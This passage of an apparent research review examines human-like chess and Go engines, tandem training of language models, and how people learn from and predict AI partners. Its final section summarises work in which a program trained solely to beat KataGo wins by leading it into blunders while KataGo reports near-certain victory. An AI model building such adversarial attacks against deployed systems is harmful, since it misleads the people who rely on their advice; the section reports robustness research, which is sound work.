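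Hamade and colleagues also weakened Stockfish until it was about as strong as Maia 1100 and used it as the weak partner. The look-ahead agent and fine-tuned Leela, both built for Maia, each scored 44%. When the look-ahead agent used a model of the weakened Stockfish instead, it scored 55%. The two weak partners were about equally strong but made different mistakes, so matching a partner's rating isn't enough. This is a good reason to train strong engines with human-like partners, even if the strong engines don't play like people.

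Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) also found in *Modeling the Centaur* that knowing the team can matter more than playing strength. In their simulation, Maia 1900 and a Leela network of similar strength each proposed a move, and a "manager" chose between them when they disagreed. Against a common opponent, Maia scored 40% alone and Leela 35%. The team scored at most 50% with a strong version of Stockfish as manager, but 54% with a manager trained only on the results of the team's games, even though that manager was given the position and not the proposed moves.

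Stockfish judged each proposed move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, although Maia and Leela would play it. But the trained manager's advantage disappeared when Shoresh and Loewenstein used stronger Leela networks. In the most unequal teams, neither manager did better than Leela alone.

### Tests with people

None of these experiments involved people. The closest human test is in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026). They trained a network on 256 million Lichess positions to predict what players of a given rating would do and how their games would end. Their method picks the move with the best predicted result if the player makes all the later moves, whereas Stockfish picks the move that is best if perfect play follows.

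In simulations with one recommended move per game, players rated 800 won over 2 percentage points more games with moves from Narayanan and colleagues' method than with Stockfish's. For players rated 2400, the difference was about 0.3 points. Detecting such small differences with real people could take tens of thousands of games, so the researchers chose 100 positions in which the network predicted an advantage of at least 20 points.

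Twenty players then played 600 blitz games from these positions, taking over after Stockfish's move, the new method's move, or an ordinary human move. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more games after the new method's moves than after either of the others (p < 0.001). At the lowest level, the advantage over Stockfish's moves was more than 35 points. Above 2000, results did not differ between the new method's moves and Stockfish's, although the network had predicted a difference.

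This confirms that weaker players sometimes can't follow up an engine's best move and do better with an objectively worse one. But because of how the team chose the positions, the result doesn't show how often this happens, and the simulations suggest that the average benefit is small. The experiment also doesn't separate moves that help the weaker player from moves that trick the opponent. The opponent was a version of the same network set to a similar level, so some of the successful moves may have been traps.

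The simulations also suggest that this kind of help works best when it is rare. For players rated 800, Narayanan and colleagues' method stayed ahead of Stockfish when it replaced up to half of the player's moves. For players rated 2400, it stayed ahead only when it replaced up to about 5% of moves. When an assistant steps in more often, the player has to follow up alone less, so Stockfish's moves become more useful.

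In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 people played hand and brain with Maia 1500, choosing before each move whether to be the hand or the brain. Against bots rated close to the players themselves, the teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4. But the players gave their partner an average of only 3.0 out of 6 for trust and 2.7 for satisfaction.

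One player chose to be the brain to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in". Another became convinced that Maia was playing badly on purpose. Human-like mistakes evidently don't make a partner trustworthy. However, the players' ratings ranged from 400 to 2200, so Maia was much too strong for some and too weak for others. Nargund and colleagues also tested no other partner, so we don't know whether players would have preferred Leela or one of the skill-compatible agents. Maia Chess offers hand and brain to the public, so a larger comparison should be feasible.

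The best evidence that a "brain" can help people comes from outside chess. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game about fighting wildfires. On each turn, an AI system removed the options it rated worst, and the person chose from the rest. People who had this help did about 30% better than people without it, and more than 2% better than the AI system alone.

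This system has a single setting, which limits how far an option's score may fall below the best one. Straitouri and colleagues adjusted that setting according to how well people did. The system doesn't predict what its partner will do. A strong system can therefore suit weaker partners without a detailed model of them, at least in a game where removing bad options leaves several reasonable ones.

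*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a maze experiment in which a language model and a person each controlled a figure, and the model decided which of them would move. The models that were good at solving mazes alone gave the person about 80% of the first moves when the person had the shorter route, and almost none when the person had no advantage. The weakest model did not make this distinction. The experiment tests whether a model hands over at the right time, but not whether the person can carry on from the model's unfinished work, since each figure has its own route.

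### Tandem training for language models

With language models, the weaker partner may have to continue the stronger model's reasoning, as a chess partner continues a game. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models the opening parts of solutions by 12 reasoning models and measured how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. More accurate models' solutions tended to be slightly less useful (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness, but the third most accurate ranked first, so strong reasoning doesn't have to be hard for a weaker model to continue.

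*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) adapts the tag-team game to make strong models' reasoning easier for weaker ones to continue. A strong model and a weak one write a solution together, and a coin flip determines which model writes each word. Training changes only the strong model, making it more likely to write the words in the solution if the final answer is correct. If the strong model writes something that the weak one can't continue, the answer will probably be wrong and earn no reward.

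One experiment used two versions of Llama 2, a small language model from 2023, on school arithmetic problems. The strong version solved 39% of the test problems and wrote its calculations in a special notation with double angle brackets. The weak version solved 24% and did not use the notation. Within 20 updates of training with the weak version as its partner, the strong version went from using the notation in 99% of its answers to 0%, and its accuracy fell to 33%. After the same kind of training without a partner, it still used the notation in 99% of its answers.

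When the weak model worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the strong model switched from English to that language within 80 updates, and its accuracy stayed above the weak model's. But notation and language are easy to change, and changing them is little evidence that a model can make a difficult argument easier to follow. In the main experiments, the strong model also learned from text the weak model had written, so it may partly have been imitating the weak model.

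*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) removed this second problem by training the strong model only on its own words. It also used harder problems, from mathematics competitions. The two partners started as identical copies of a model with 4 billion parameters, and only one continued to learn. The partners again switched at word boundaries, because switching at the end of each sentence would have let the strong model keep control by never finishing one.

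In the test, the partners took turns writing one reasoning step at a time. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was correct. "Penalty" means ordinary training with a KL penalty for moving away from the weak model's predictions.

| Training | Strong model alone | With weak partner | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| Weak penalty | 55.2% | 52.1% | 94.3% |
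| Strong penalty | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

Tandem training barely changed how well the strong model worked alone, and it nearly eliminated the loss in performance from sharing the work. The gain of 2.3 points over ordinary training is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010 in a test on three of the four problem sets). The weak model also predicted the tandem-trained model's reasoning, word by word, better than it predicted the reasoning of the model with ordinary training.

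A strong penalty made the model's reasoning at least as predictable to its partner as tandem training did, but the team solved fewer problems. As in chess, keeping the strong partner similar to the weak one was less effective than training it on what the two could achieve together. Jiao and colleagues caution that a team's success doesn't prove the weak model understands the reasoning, since the weak model may correct errors or solve part of the problem on its own.

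The timing of a strong model's help also matters. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), pairs of models worked on a task in which each had an incomplete map. A single opening message from a strong model greatly improved the results of two weak ones, mostly by setting up shared coordinates. When the strong model joined later to rescue a conversation between weak models, it helped less the longer they had been talking.

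In all the tandem-training experiments, the weak partner was another language model. Jiao and colleagues would like to train with partners set to particular levels of human skill, but they say that no sufficiently accurate models of such partners exist for general language tasks. Maia provides such models for chess, so researchers could test a skill-compatible engine with human partners in chess first.

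## Do people learn more from an engine matched to their level?

A teacher, unlike a teammate, should leave the player stronger in later games played without it. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial comparing how much people learn from human-like and standard engines, although people who build human-like engines have long said that theirs should make better teachers. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it concerns players far stronger than beginners.

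### The case for a matched teacher

Learners can only use advice they can follow up. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the lines engines recommend often exceed what most players can work out, and that engines should simplify their advice for beginners. Similarly, in the experiment by Narayanan and colleagues, players rated below 2000 did better after moves chosen for their level. But the experiment didn't test whether the players would later find such moves themselves.

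A matched engine could also help choose better lessons. The Maia team wants to use its models to identify a player's predictable mistakes because, as Ashton Anderson says in a University of Toronto article, ordinary engines "can't separate out what you should work on". The team's website, Maia Chess, calls the original model "a powerful tool for improvement" but offers no results from learners.

Close games against a beatable opponent give a learner decisions that affect the result, and occasional wins may keep them practising. Tang and colleagues randomly assigned Lichess players who challenged their bots to either the original Maia or Maia-2. Of those who played Maia, 40.3% asked for a rematch, compared with 41.2% for Maia-2. Both engines are human-like, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have given up sooner against Stockfish. The researchers hope Maia-2 will be used in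 learning aids, but say it can't yet replace skilled human tutors.

A drawback of a matched opponent is that it punishes only the mistakes that players of its level notice. Suppose three in ten players rated 1200 see how to refute a certain bad move. A stronger opponent would punish the move every time, but an engine that samples its moves at the 1200 level will let it pass seven times out of ten, and the learner may conclude that it was fine.

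### Choosing which mistake to review

A strong engine can measure how much a mistake worsened a player's position, and an imitation model can estimate what share of players at each rating would have avoided it. To get that estimate, a program adds up the model's probabilities for all the moves that the strong engine evaluates as sound. The program can then look for mistakes that players at the next level no longer make.

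Suppose a player rated 1200 makes two mistakes in a game, and each lowers their winning chance by 20 percentage points. In the first, they overlook that a pawn can attack two of their pieces at once. In the second, they exchange queens and reach an endgame that is lost for a reason many moves deep. The model gives these estimates:

| Mistake | Players rated 1200 who avoid it | Players rated 1400 who avoid it |
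|---|---|---|
| Overlooked pawn attack | 55% | 80% |
| Bad queen exchange | 30% | 33% |

If reviewing a mistake brings the player up to the 1400 standard, the expected saving each time a similar position arises is

pawn attack: (0.80 − 0.55) × 20 = 5 points

queen exchange: (0.33 − 0.30) × 20 = 0.6 points

The player should therefore review the pawn attack first. The order would change only if positions like the second came up more than eight times as often.

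KataGo's developers suggest that other developers could build a similar filter for Go. If the Human SL network predicts that even a moderately stronger player would probably miss a move, a teaching program could skip that move and instead show a mistake that players of the learner's rank should have avoided. KataGo's developers give no results from a finished tool.

The two methods sometimes rank the same mistake differently. Suppose the same player leaves the queen to be taken, which 95% of players rated 1200 and 97% of those rated 1400 avoid. KataGo's filter would rank this mistake near the top, because players of that level should get it right. The calculation above gives a saving of only 0.4 points, and Anderson's approach might classify it as a random slip. But if the player does it in every other game, it's the most urgent thing to fix. Group averages don't show how often one player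 makes a mistake, so the program would also need the player's own record.

Both methods need a model whose predictions change sensibly with rating, which was a main reason for building Maia-2. They also assume that a 1200-rated player should study the mistakes that 1400-rated players make less often. Better players may avoid the pawn attack because they look ahead better in general. If so, studying that one pattern might help less than the calculation implies.

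### Practice against chess computers

From 1977, people in Western Europe could buy a chess computer to play against at home, but people in the Soviet Union could hardly get one until 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, estimated how much the machines helped by comparing how the ratings of about 19,000 tournament players changed in the two regions between 1970 and 2000.

Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points, enough to raise the expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. Western players pulled ahead after 1977 and lost that lead after 1989, so a lasting difference between the regions can't easily explain the gain. Gaessler and Piezunka knew where players lived but not who used a computer, so their average includes people who never did. The benefit to those who practised with one was probably larger.

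The early machines varied their play so little as White that people usually played White against them. If practice caused the improvement, players should have improved more with White than with Black. They did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The benefit went mostly to players weaker than the best computer on sale at the time. Gaessler and Piezunka think this is because a stronger machine makes moves the player can't anticipate. This suggests that a practice opponent should be at least as strong as the learner, but it doesn't show how much stronger. The best machine on sale is only a rough guide to what each player practised against.

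Players also gained more where human opponents were scarce. The effect was about a quarter smaller for each standard deviation increase in a country's chess events per player. Computers were evidently valuable partly because they were always available. On Lichess, a learner can now find a human opponent of similar strength within seconds, so a human-like engine has to offer more than a game at the learner's level.

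Gaessler and Piezunka also asked whether chess computers prepared people for human mistakes. They examined 93,306 games between players from the two regions and counted a move as a blunder if its centipawn loss was among the highest 10%. A blunder by the opponent raised the chance of winning by 32.4 percentage points for players without access to chess computers and by 29.6 points for players with access. The difference of 2.8 points has a standard error of 1.3, so it is probably real but could be very small.

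Players with access to chess computers were 7.7 points more likely to win when their opponent didn't blunder, and 4.9 points more likely to win when their opponent did. Gaessler and Piezunka's explanation for the smaller advantage against opponents who blundered is that people blunder when they are tired or distracted and machines don't, so people who practise against machines see fewer blunders to exploit. They suggest that an engine might train people better if it sometimes made human-like mistakes.

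The study supports only part of the case for Maia. It suggests that people need practice against opponents who blunder, but it doesn't compare human blunders with the different mistakes of a weakened engine. A Stockfish that loses a piece at random also gives the learner something to punish. To show that human-like mistakes are better practice, an experiment would have to compare two opponents that blunder equally often, with only one making human-like blunders.

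### Feedback from a strong engine

Learners can also review their finished games with an engine. On Lichess, anyone can have a strong engine show how much each move weakened their position and what the best move was. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) studied over five years of data on 52,000 players and found that 29% had analysed at least one of their first 50 games, but the average player had analysed only 1.2 of those 50.

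People who used the feedback improved more, but they were also more motivated. Once Riedl and Bogert accounted for motivation, the feedback had no average effect on learning. Stronger players used it more often and more productively, so the gap between strong and weak players grew.

We would expect this if ordinary engine feedback is too advanced for weaker players, but there are simpler explanations. Analysing one game in 40 is unlikely to change anyone's play much, and weaker players may have looked at the feedback less carefully. Riedl and Bogert could see which players asked for feedback, but not how much thought those players gave it. If the main problem is motivation, matching feedback to the player's level will help only if it also gets people to use the feedback.

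In Gaessler and Piezunka's study, by contrast, weaker players gained the most, and ratings spread out less in Western Europe than in the Soviet Union during the 1980s. But the weakest players had a tournament rating of about 1800, well above beginner level. The studies also cover different kinds of practice. A chess computer makes the learner choose a move on every turn, while a learner can click through an engine's analysis without thinking.

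### Experts who learned from superhuman play

Professional Go players changed how they played after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to analyze more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. According to Scientific American, move quality had been roughly constant for 66 years and then began to rise. Players also started to leave known patterns earlier. Before AlphaGo, their new moves had on average been worse than familiar ones, but afterwards novelty and quality rose together.

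Shin and colleagues say only that superhuman AI "may have improved" human decisions, since a change over time could have other causes. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, reports that Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new engines, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Military service may also have left the soldiers less time to practise, but the comparison makes it more likely that the engines caused the improvement. In another study the review covers, move quality rose by two percentage points in less than two years after a free engine came out, and younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

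These players learned from programs that had not learned to play like people, but the studies don't show how much the players understood. A professional can memorise an engine's opening moves and score better without being able to explain them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested understanding more directly, using new positions that the players could not have memorised.

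They first looked for ideas that AlphaZero used but people didn't. When AlphaZero searches, it prefers one line of moves to others. Schut and colleagues looked for a pattern in the network's internal numbers, represented by a vector v, that was stronger along the preferred line than along a worse one:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's internal numbers after t moves of the preferred and worse lines. The method chooses a vector that meets this condition and has mostly zero entries, so that it represents a single idea. Schut and colleagues call each vector a concept and use other positions that satisfy the condition as examples of it.

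Schut and colleagues tried teaching the candidate concepts to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and discarded 97.6% of them as poor lessons. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than human games did. Although the play was unlike human play, the researchers had still chosen lessons that a weaker student, in this case a network, could learn.

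Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
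| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the natural move was to develop a bishop to a central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the enemy king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles on it before studying it, and two of four new ones afterward.

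The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. On average they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but a simple calculation from these results gives at least 0.3. The improvement would still be statistically significant, at nearly three standard errors.

The experiment had no control group, so it can't show whether the grandmasters learned the specific concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they may simply have started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept. A group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions before taking the same final test would help separate the two explanations. The scoring may also have understated what the grandmasters learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments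 and then chose another.

### Would beginners learn the same way?

Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they thought AlphaZero's ideas might lie just beyond what these players could manage alone, where a learner can make progress with guidance. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), lists three of the four players at ratings of 2700–2800 and the other at 2600–2700. If learners need to be that close to the teacher's level, the study supports matching the engine to the learner. A beginner who is still learning to notice attacked pieces would learn little from a bishop retreat that prepares a queen sacrifice several moves later.

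The evidence from Go doesn't settle the question either. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* says that both amateurs and professionals have noticeably improved since superhuman programs became common study tools. But the study it cites for the improvement in moves, by Shin and colleagues, covers only professionals.

Narayanan and colleagues' results suggest that matching matters less as players get stronger, since players rated above 2000 did equally well after Stockfish's moves. In a preliminary analysis, they compared the positions where their method would step in for players of different strength. For weak players, but not strong ones, these were often positions in which the enemy king was poorly defended, perhaps because strong players already know how to finish an attack. A teacher could use this kind of analysis to find the skills that a group lacks.

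Still, beginners don't need a special engine for every lesson. If a player leaves a rook where a bishop can take it, Stockfish can show the problem in one move, and a human coach would probably point out the same thing. Matching should matter more when the engine's preferred move works only because of a long sequence of later moves, or when a game contains 20 mistakes and the learner has time to study two. Because beginners make many mistakes, choosing which ones to study may help them more than replacing the engine's recommended moves.

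### Explanation as an alternative to matching

A strong engine can also be made useful to a learner by having it explain its moves. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Queen, a system built for this purpose that joins a Leela network to a small language model. The language model can use the chess network's internal numbers as it writes. For each position, Queen recommends a move, predicts the moves that should follow, and explains both in ordinary English.

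The language model first learned to answer questions about a position, such as which pieces can give check. It then learned the format of an explanation from examples written by GPT-5.6-Sol, a general-purpose language model. Queen then improved in seven rounds. In each round, it explained a position and the positions that would arise after three promising moves. Another language model combined these explanations into one that showed why the best move was better than the others, and Queen trained on the result. Stockfish checked the moves.

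Queen's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697 on a scale based on Lichess, where the median grandmaster has a blitz rating of 2730. GPT-5.6-Sol reached 2071. In 1,000 ordinary positions, Queen's first move avoided a serious mistake 97.1% of the time, but only 66.6% of its predicted lines were free of mistakes.

Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol grade the explanations from 1 to 5. Queen's scored 4.45 for fluency and 3.51 for considering the right lines, but only 2.76 for their use of chess ideas. GPT-5.6-Sol gave its own explanations 3.61 for chess ideas. A model may favour its own writing, but Bhaskar and colleagues agree that Queen sometimes describes patterns that aren't on the board. Beginners might learn these errors, which a strong player would notice. Since the judge was a language model, the scores don't measure whether people learn from the explanations.

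Explaining moves is a different problem from matching a learner's level. Queen can explain why a move is good, but it takes only a position and some text as input, with no separate setting for the learner's rating. It is meant to find the strongest move, which may lead to a position the learner can't handle. Its explanations cover an average of 30 half-moves in total, which is a lot for a beginner to follow. Queen also doesn't use the learner's level to decide which of 20 mistakes to discuss. A teaching program could use an imitation model to choose the mistake, a strong engine to check the better move, and a language model to explain it briefly.

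The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study improved without any explanation in words, so experts may need only good examples. Beginners probably have more trouble working out the idea behind a line of moves, and an explanation could help them the most.

### What a trial would have to compare

A trial could randomly assign beginners to practise against a human-like engine matched to their level, a weakened Stockfish of the same strength, or a human-like engine set 200 points higher. Comparing the first two groups would show whether human-like mistakes matter, and comparing the first and third would show whether a close match in strength does. Half the players in each group could also receive explanations of their mistakes. Everyone should practise for the same amount of time and then play people, because players might learn only how to beat the engine they practised against.

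If rating changes during the trial have a standard deviation of 100 points, the trial would need about 400 players in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an 11-point difference, as large as the effect of access to chess computers, would take about 1,300 players per group. Lichess has enough players, and Tang and colleagues have already randomised people between engines there. They recorded whether players asked for a rematch, but a learning trial would have to follow each player's rating for months.

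## Are human-like engines easier to predict?

People can plan around a teammate's or teacher's behavior, including its mistakes, if they know what to expect. Move-matching accuracy measures only how well an engine predicts people, not how well people can predict the engine. "Predictable" can mean three things: another program can forecast the engine's moves, a person can forecast them, or a person knows when the engine is likely to go wrong. An engine can be predictable in one sense but not the others.

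### Forecasting the next move

Suppose that in some position half of players rated 1500 choose move A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C, and that B is the best move. A human-like engine that samples its moves plays all three in those proportions. Even a program with an exact copy of the engine would do best to predict A every time, and it would be right half the time. If a strong engine always plays B, a copy of it will predict its move perfectly.

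A person has no copy to consult. One simple way to forecast an engine is to name the move you would play yourself. If players rated 1500 do this, their guess will match the sampling engine's move with probability

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

and the strong engine's move with probability 0.30.

| How the engine chooses | An exact copy is right | A player who guesses their own move is right |
|---|---|---|
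| Samples its moves | 50% | 38% |
| Always plays the likeliest move, A | 100% | 50% |
| Always plays the best move, B | 100% | 30% |

If A were also the best move, players would predict the strong engine correctly 50% of the time, more often than they would predict the engine that samples. Such cases must be common, because people find plenty of good moves. Copying the variety of human play therefore makes an engine harder to predict, for people as well as for programs.

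Real engines show the same trade-off. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's tests on players rated 1900, Maia 1900 matched about 53% of moves, the strongest Leela network 46% and the strongest Stockfish 41%. Players who expect an engine to choose the move they would play themselves would therefore be right somewhat more often with Maia. But if a human-like engine samples its moves, the advantage over Leela may disappear. A move sampled from Allie would match the person's 43.5% of the time by *UniMaia*'s figures, although that test used different positions.

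McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also compared the engines with each other and found that Maia 1900 chose the same move as the strongest Leela network in 63% of positions. So a model built to predict people predicted a strong engine better than it predicted people. This is probably because each network always chooses the same move in a given position, while people of the same rating choose different ones. Strength alone doesn't make engines play alike, since that Leela network and the strongest Stockfish agreed in only 47% of positions.

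People could also forecast more cleverly, for example by looking for a better move than they would normally play when they know the engine is strong. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether people can forecast Maia's or Human SL's moves better than Stockfish's or KataGo's. Such a test could be small. If people were right about one engine 53% of the time and the other 46%, about 800 independent forecasts for each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should report positions with one clearly best move separately, because both Maia and Leela match people more often in these positions, which would make any two engines look similar.

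### Forecasting mistakes

Researchers know more about when people blunder, and a faithful human-like engine should blunder in the same places. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied chess positions with at most six pieces. Computers have solved all of these, so a lookup table gives the result with perfect play. They counted a move as a blunder only if it made that result worse, for example by turning a win into a draw. They had 24.6 million positions from amateur games on an internet server and 880,000 from international tournaments.

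They measured how dangerous a position is by its blunder potential, β, which is the share of legal moves that are blunders. A simple formula roughly describes how often people go wrong. It assumes that a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder:

probability of a blunder = β / (β + c(1 − β))

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players. When half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of about 6% for amateurs and 1% for tournament players. When nine in ten are blunders, the rates are 38% and 8%. So tournament players blunder more often in a very dangerous position than amateurs do in a moderately dangerous one.

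The researchers then trained a program to predict blunders, using 600,000 positions, half of which had led to a blunder. Blunder potential alone gave 73% accuracy, and adding other measures of the position's difficulty raised this to 75%. The players' ratings alone gave only 55% and the time left gave 53%, and neither improved the prediction once the program had the difficulty measures. Skill still matters, because ratings gave 62% accuracy when the researchers compared players in exactly the same position. But the position is probably a better guide than the engine's rating to when a human-like engine will go wrong.

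Players blundered more often when they thought longer, even in the same position, probably because those who saw the answer moved quickly. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

The same researchers came closest to testing human forecasting with a quiz they posted on two chess forums. Each question showed two positions, with the players' ratings and remaining time, and asked in which one White had blundered. The 720 participants gave about 6,000 answers and were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program. The program had an advantage because its measure of blunder potential came from the table of perfect play. If an engine blunders where people do, players should be able to foresee its blunders about as well as they foresee human ones, though they may still make the same mistakes themselves. The quiz contained only human games, but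 a version with games by Maia and a weakened Stockfish would test this directly.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a network separate from Maia to predict blunders in ordinary positions. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's winning chance by at least 10 percentage points. Given only the board, the network was right 67.7% of the time on a test set in which half the moves were blunders. Adding the ratings, the clock and Stockfish's evaluation raised this to 71.7%. Another network predicted whether more than a tenth of the players had blundered in positions that had occurred in more than ten games, and it was right 76.9% of the time. Predicting what a group will do is easier because individual lapses partly cancel out.

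These accuracies would be less impressive in a real game, where most moves are not blunders. If 5% of moves were blunders and the network classified both blunders and sound moves with 71.7% accuracy, it would correctly flag 3.6 blunders in every 100 moves and raise 26.9 false alarms. About one in eight of its warnings would be correct.

Maia itself predicts which move a person will play, not whether that move will be a mistake. Anderson and colleagues on the Maia team reported that it predicts the exact move in more than a quarter of terrible blunders. That figure covers only cases where the player did blunder, so it doesn't show how often Maia predicts a blunder that the player doesn't make. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used the Maia networks to predict blunders, the results were much worse than with the specialised network.

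*Otter* (2026), which describes a newer imitation model, says that the model systematically underpredicts blunders and that all earlier models of human chess do too. This is true of a model's most likely move, because most mistakes are moves that only a minority of players would choose. It needn't be true of moves sampled from the model's predicted probabilities, since Dziwniel and Lu nearly matched the human blunder rate in time trouble by giving their model the clock time as an input.

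### Learning where a system fails

People seem to base their expectations of where a system will fail on their experience of other people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, asked 911 participants to predict whether ChatGPT would solve school mathematics problems, and 222 others to predict whether a randomly chosen person would. Both groups expected more failures on problems that people find hard, although the effect was about half as strong for ChatGPT. But the 2023 version of ChatGPT used in the study was no more likely to fail on problems people find hard than on problems they find easy.

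This habit may be the best reason to expect a human-like engine's failures to be easier to predict. If an engine errs where people do, expectations based on people will be roughly right. But the engine has to behave like a person, because only seeming like one can make matters worse. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people repeatedly assign problems to an AI or a person and see the results. The best policy was to give the AI only the problems that people found hard. When the AI had a name and typed its answers, 55% of participants settled on this policy, compared with 73% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

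Mistakes that no person would make also reduce trust. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot. Of those who saw answers that misunderstood the question in a way a person might, 49% then asked for a link to the chatbot. Only 39% asked for the link after seeing equally useless but stranger answers. The chatbot was usually very helpful, so its strange mistakes made it look worse than it was.

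A more capable system can disappoint the people who rely on it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people use a model's answer to one question to judge whether it can answer another. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

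Experience can correct people's wrong expectations of an AI if its failures follow a simple pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game in which an AI called Marvin recommended a verdict on each object on an assembly line. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the computer work out the right verdict, which earned nothing. They couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin failed. Each version of the game had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter.

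With these payoffs, a worker can earn more from a system whose errors are predictable than from a more accurate one. Suppose one system fails on all small circles, which make up 10% of the objects, and another fails on a random 5%. Over 100 objects, a worker who has learned the first system's pattern accepts only the 90 correct recommendations and earns $3.60. With the second system, the worker does best by accepting everything, which earns 95 × 4 − 5 × 16 = 300 cents, or $3.00.

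Workers learned simple patterns, but they scored lower when the pattern was more complicated or the objects had more features. Randomness also made learning harder. Workers' choices still improved with practice when Marvin failed on some of the objects that fitted the pattern and none of the others. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the others, the share of workers making the best choice stayed near 50%. They had little reason to learn this pattern, since accepting a recommendation on an object outside it earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent.

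A human-like engine that samples its moves fails in much the same way. It blunders more often in difficult positions, but not every time, and it sometimes blunders in easy ones. Players might therefore find it hard to learn from experience to predict when the engine will fail. But chess players have seen human mistakes for years, while Marvin's workers had to learn an invented pattern from scratch.

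*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) goes further and trains systems to suit the people who will decide whether to trust them. It assumes a user who either accepts the system's recommendation or solves the task alone. A correct decision is worth 1 point, a mistake costs β points (not the blunder potential above), and solving the task alone costs λ. If the user alone would be right with probability a, accepting pays when the system's confidence is at least

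a − λ/(1 + β)

With a = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 75%. The user ignores any recommendation below it, so the system's accuracy there doesn't affect the team. A developer can give up some accuracy in those cases to gain more above the threshold.

On an artificial dataset designed to show the effect, this training lowered the system's accuracy from 85.8% to 69.3% but raised the team's actual score from 0.593 to 0.654. The results on real data were less convincing. On predicting hospital deaths, the system's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 87.7% and the team's expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760, but the team's actual score fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The actual score fell on all four real datasets, with both kinds of model. The expected score gives extra credit for confidence in the right answer, so it can rise even if the team makes no more correct decisions. The experiment had no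 human participants. It shows that the most accurate system isn't always the best teammate, but it doesn't show that this training produces better teammates in practice.

### Failures of superhuman Go programs

Users who accept only confident advice can still make serious mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it ran 10 million simulations per move. The attacking program loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it into blunders that a person would avoid.

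For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. This estimate often collapsed only one move before the decisive loss. A user who followed the threshold rule would therefore have accepted its moves almost to the end.

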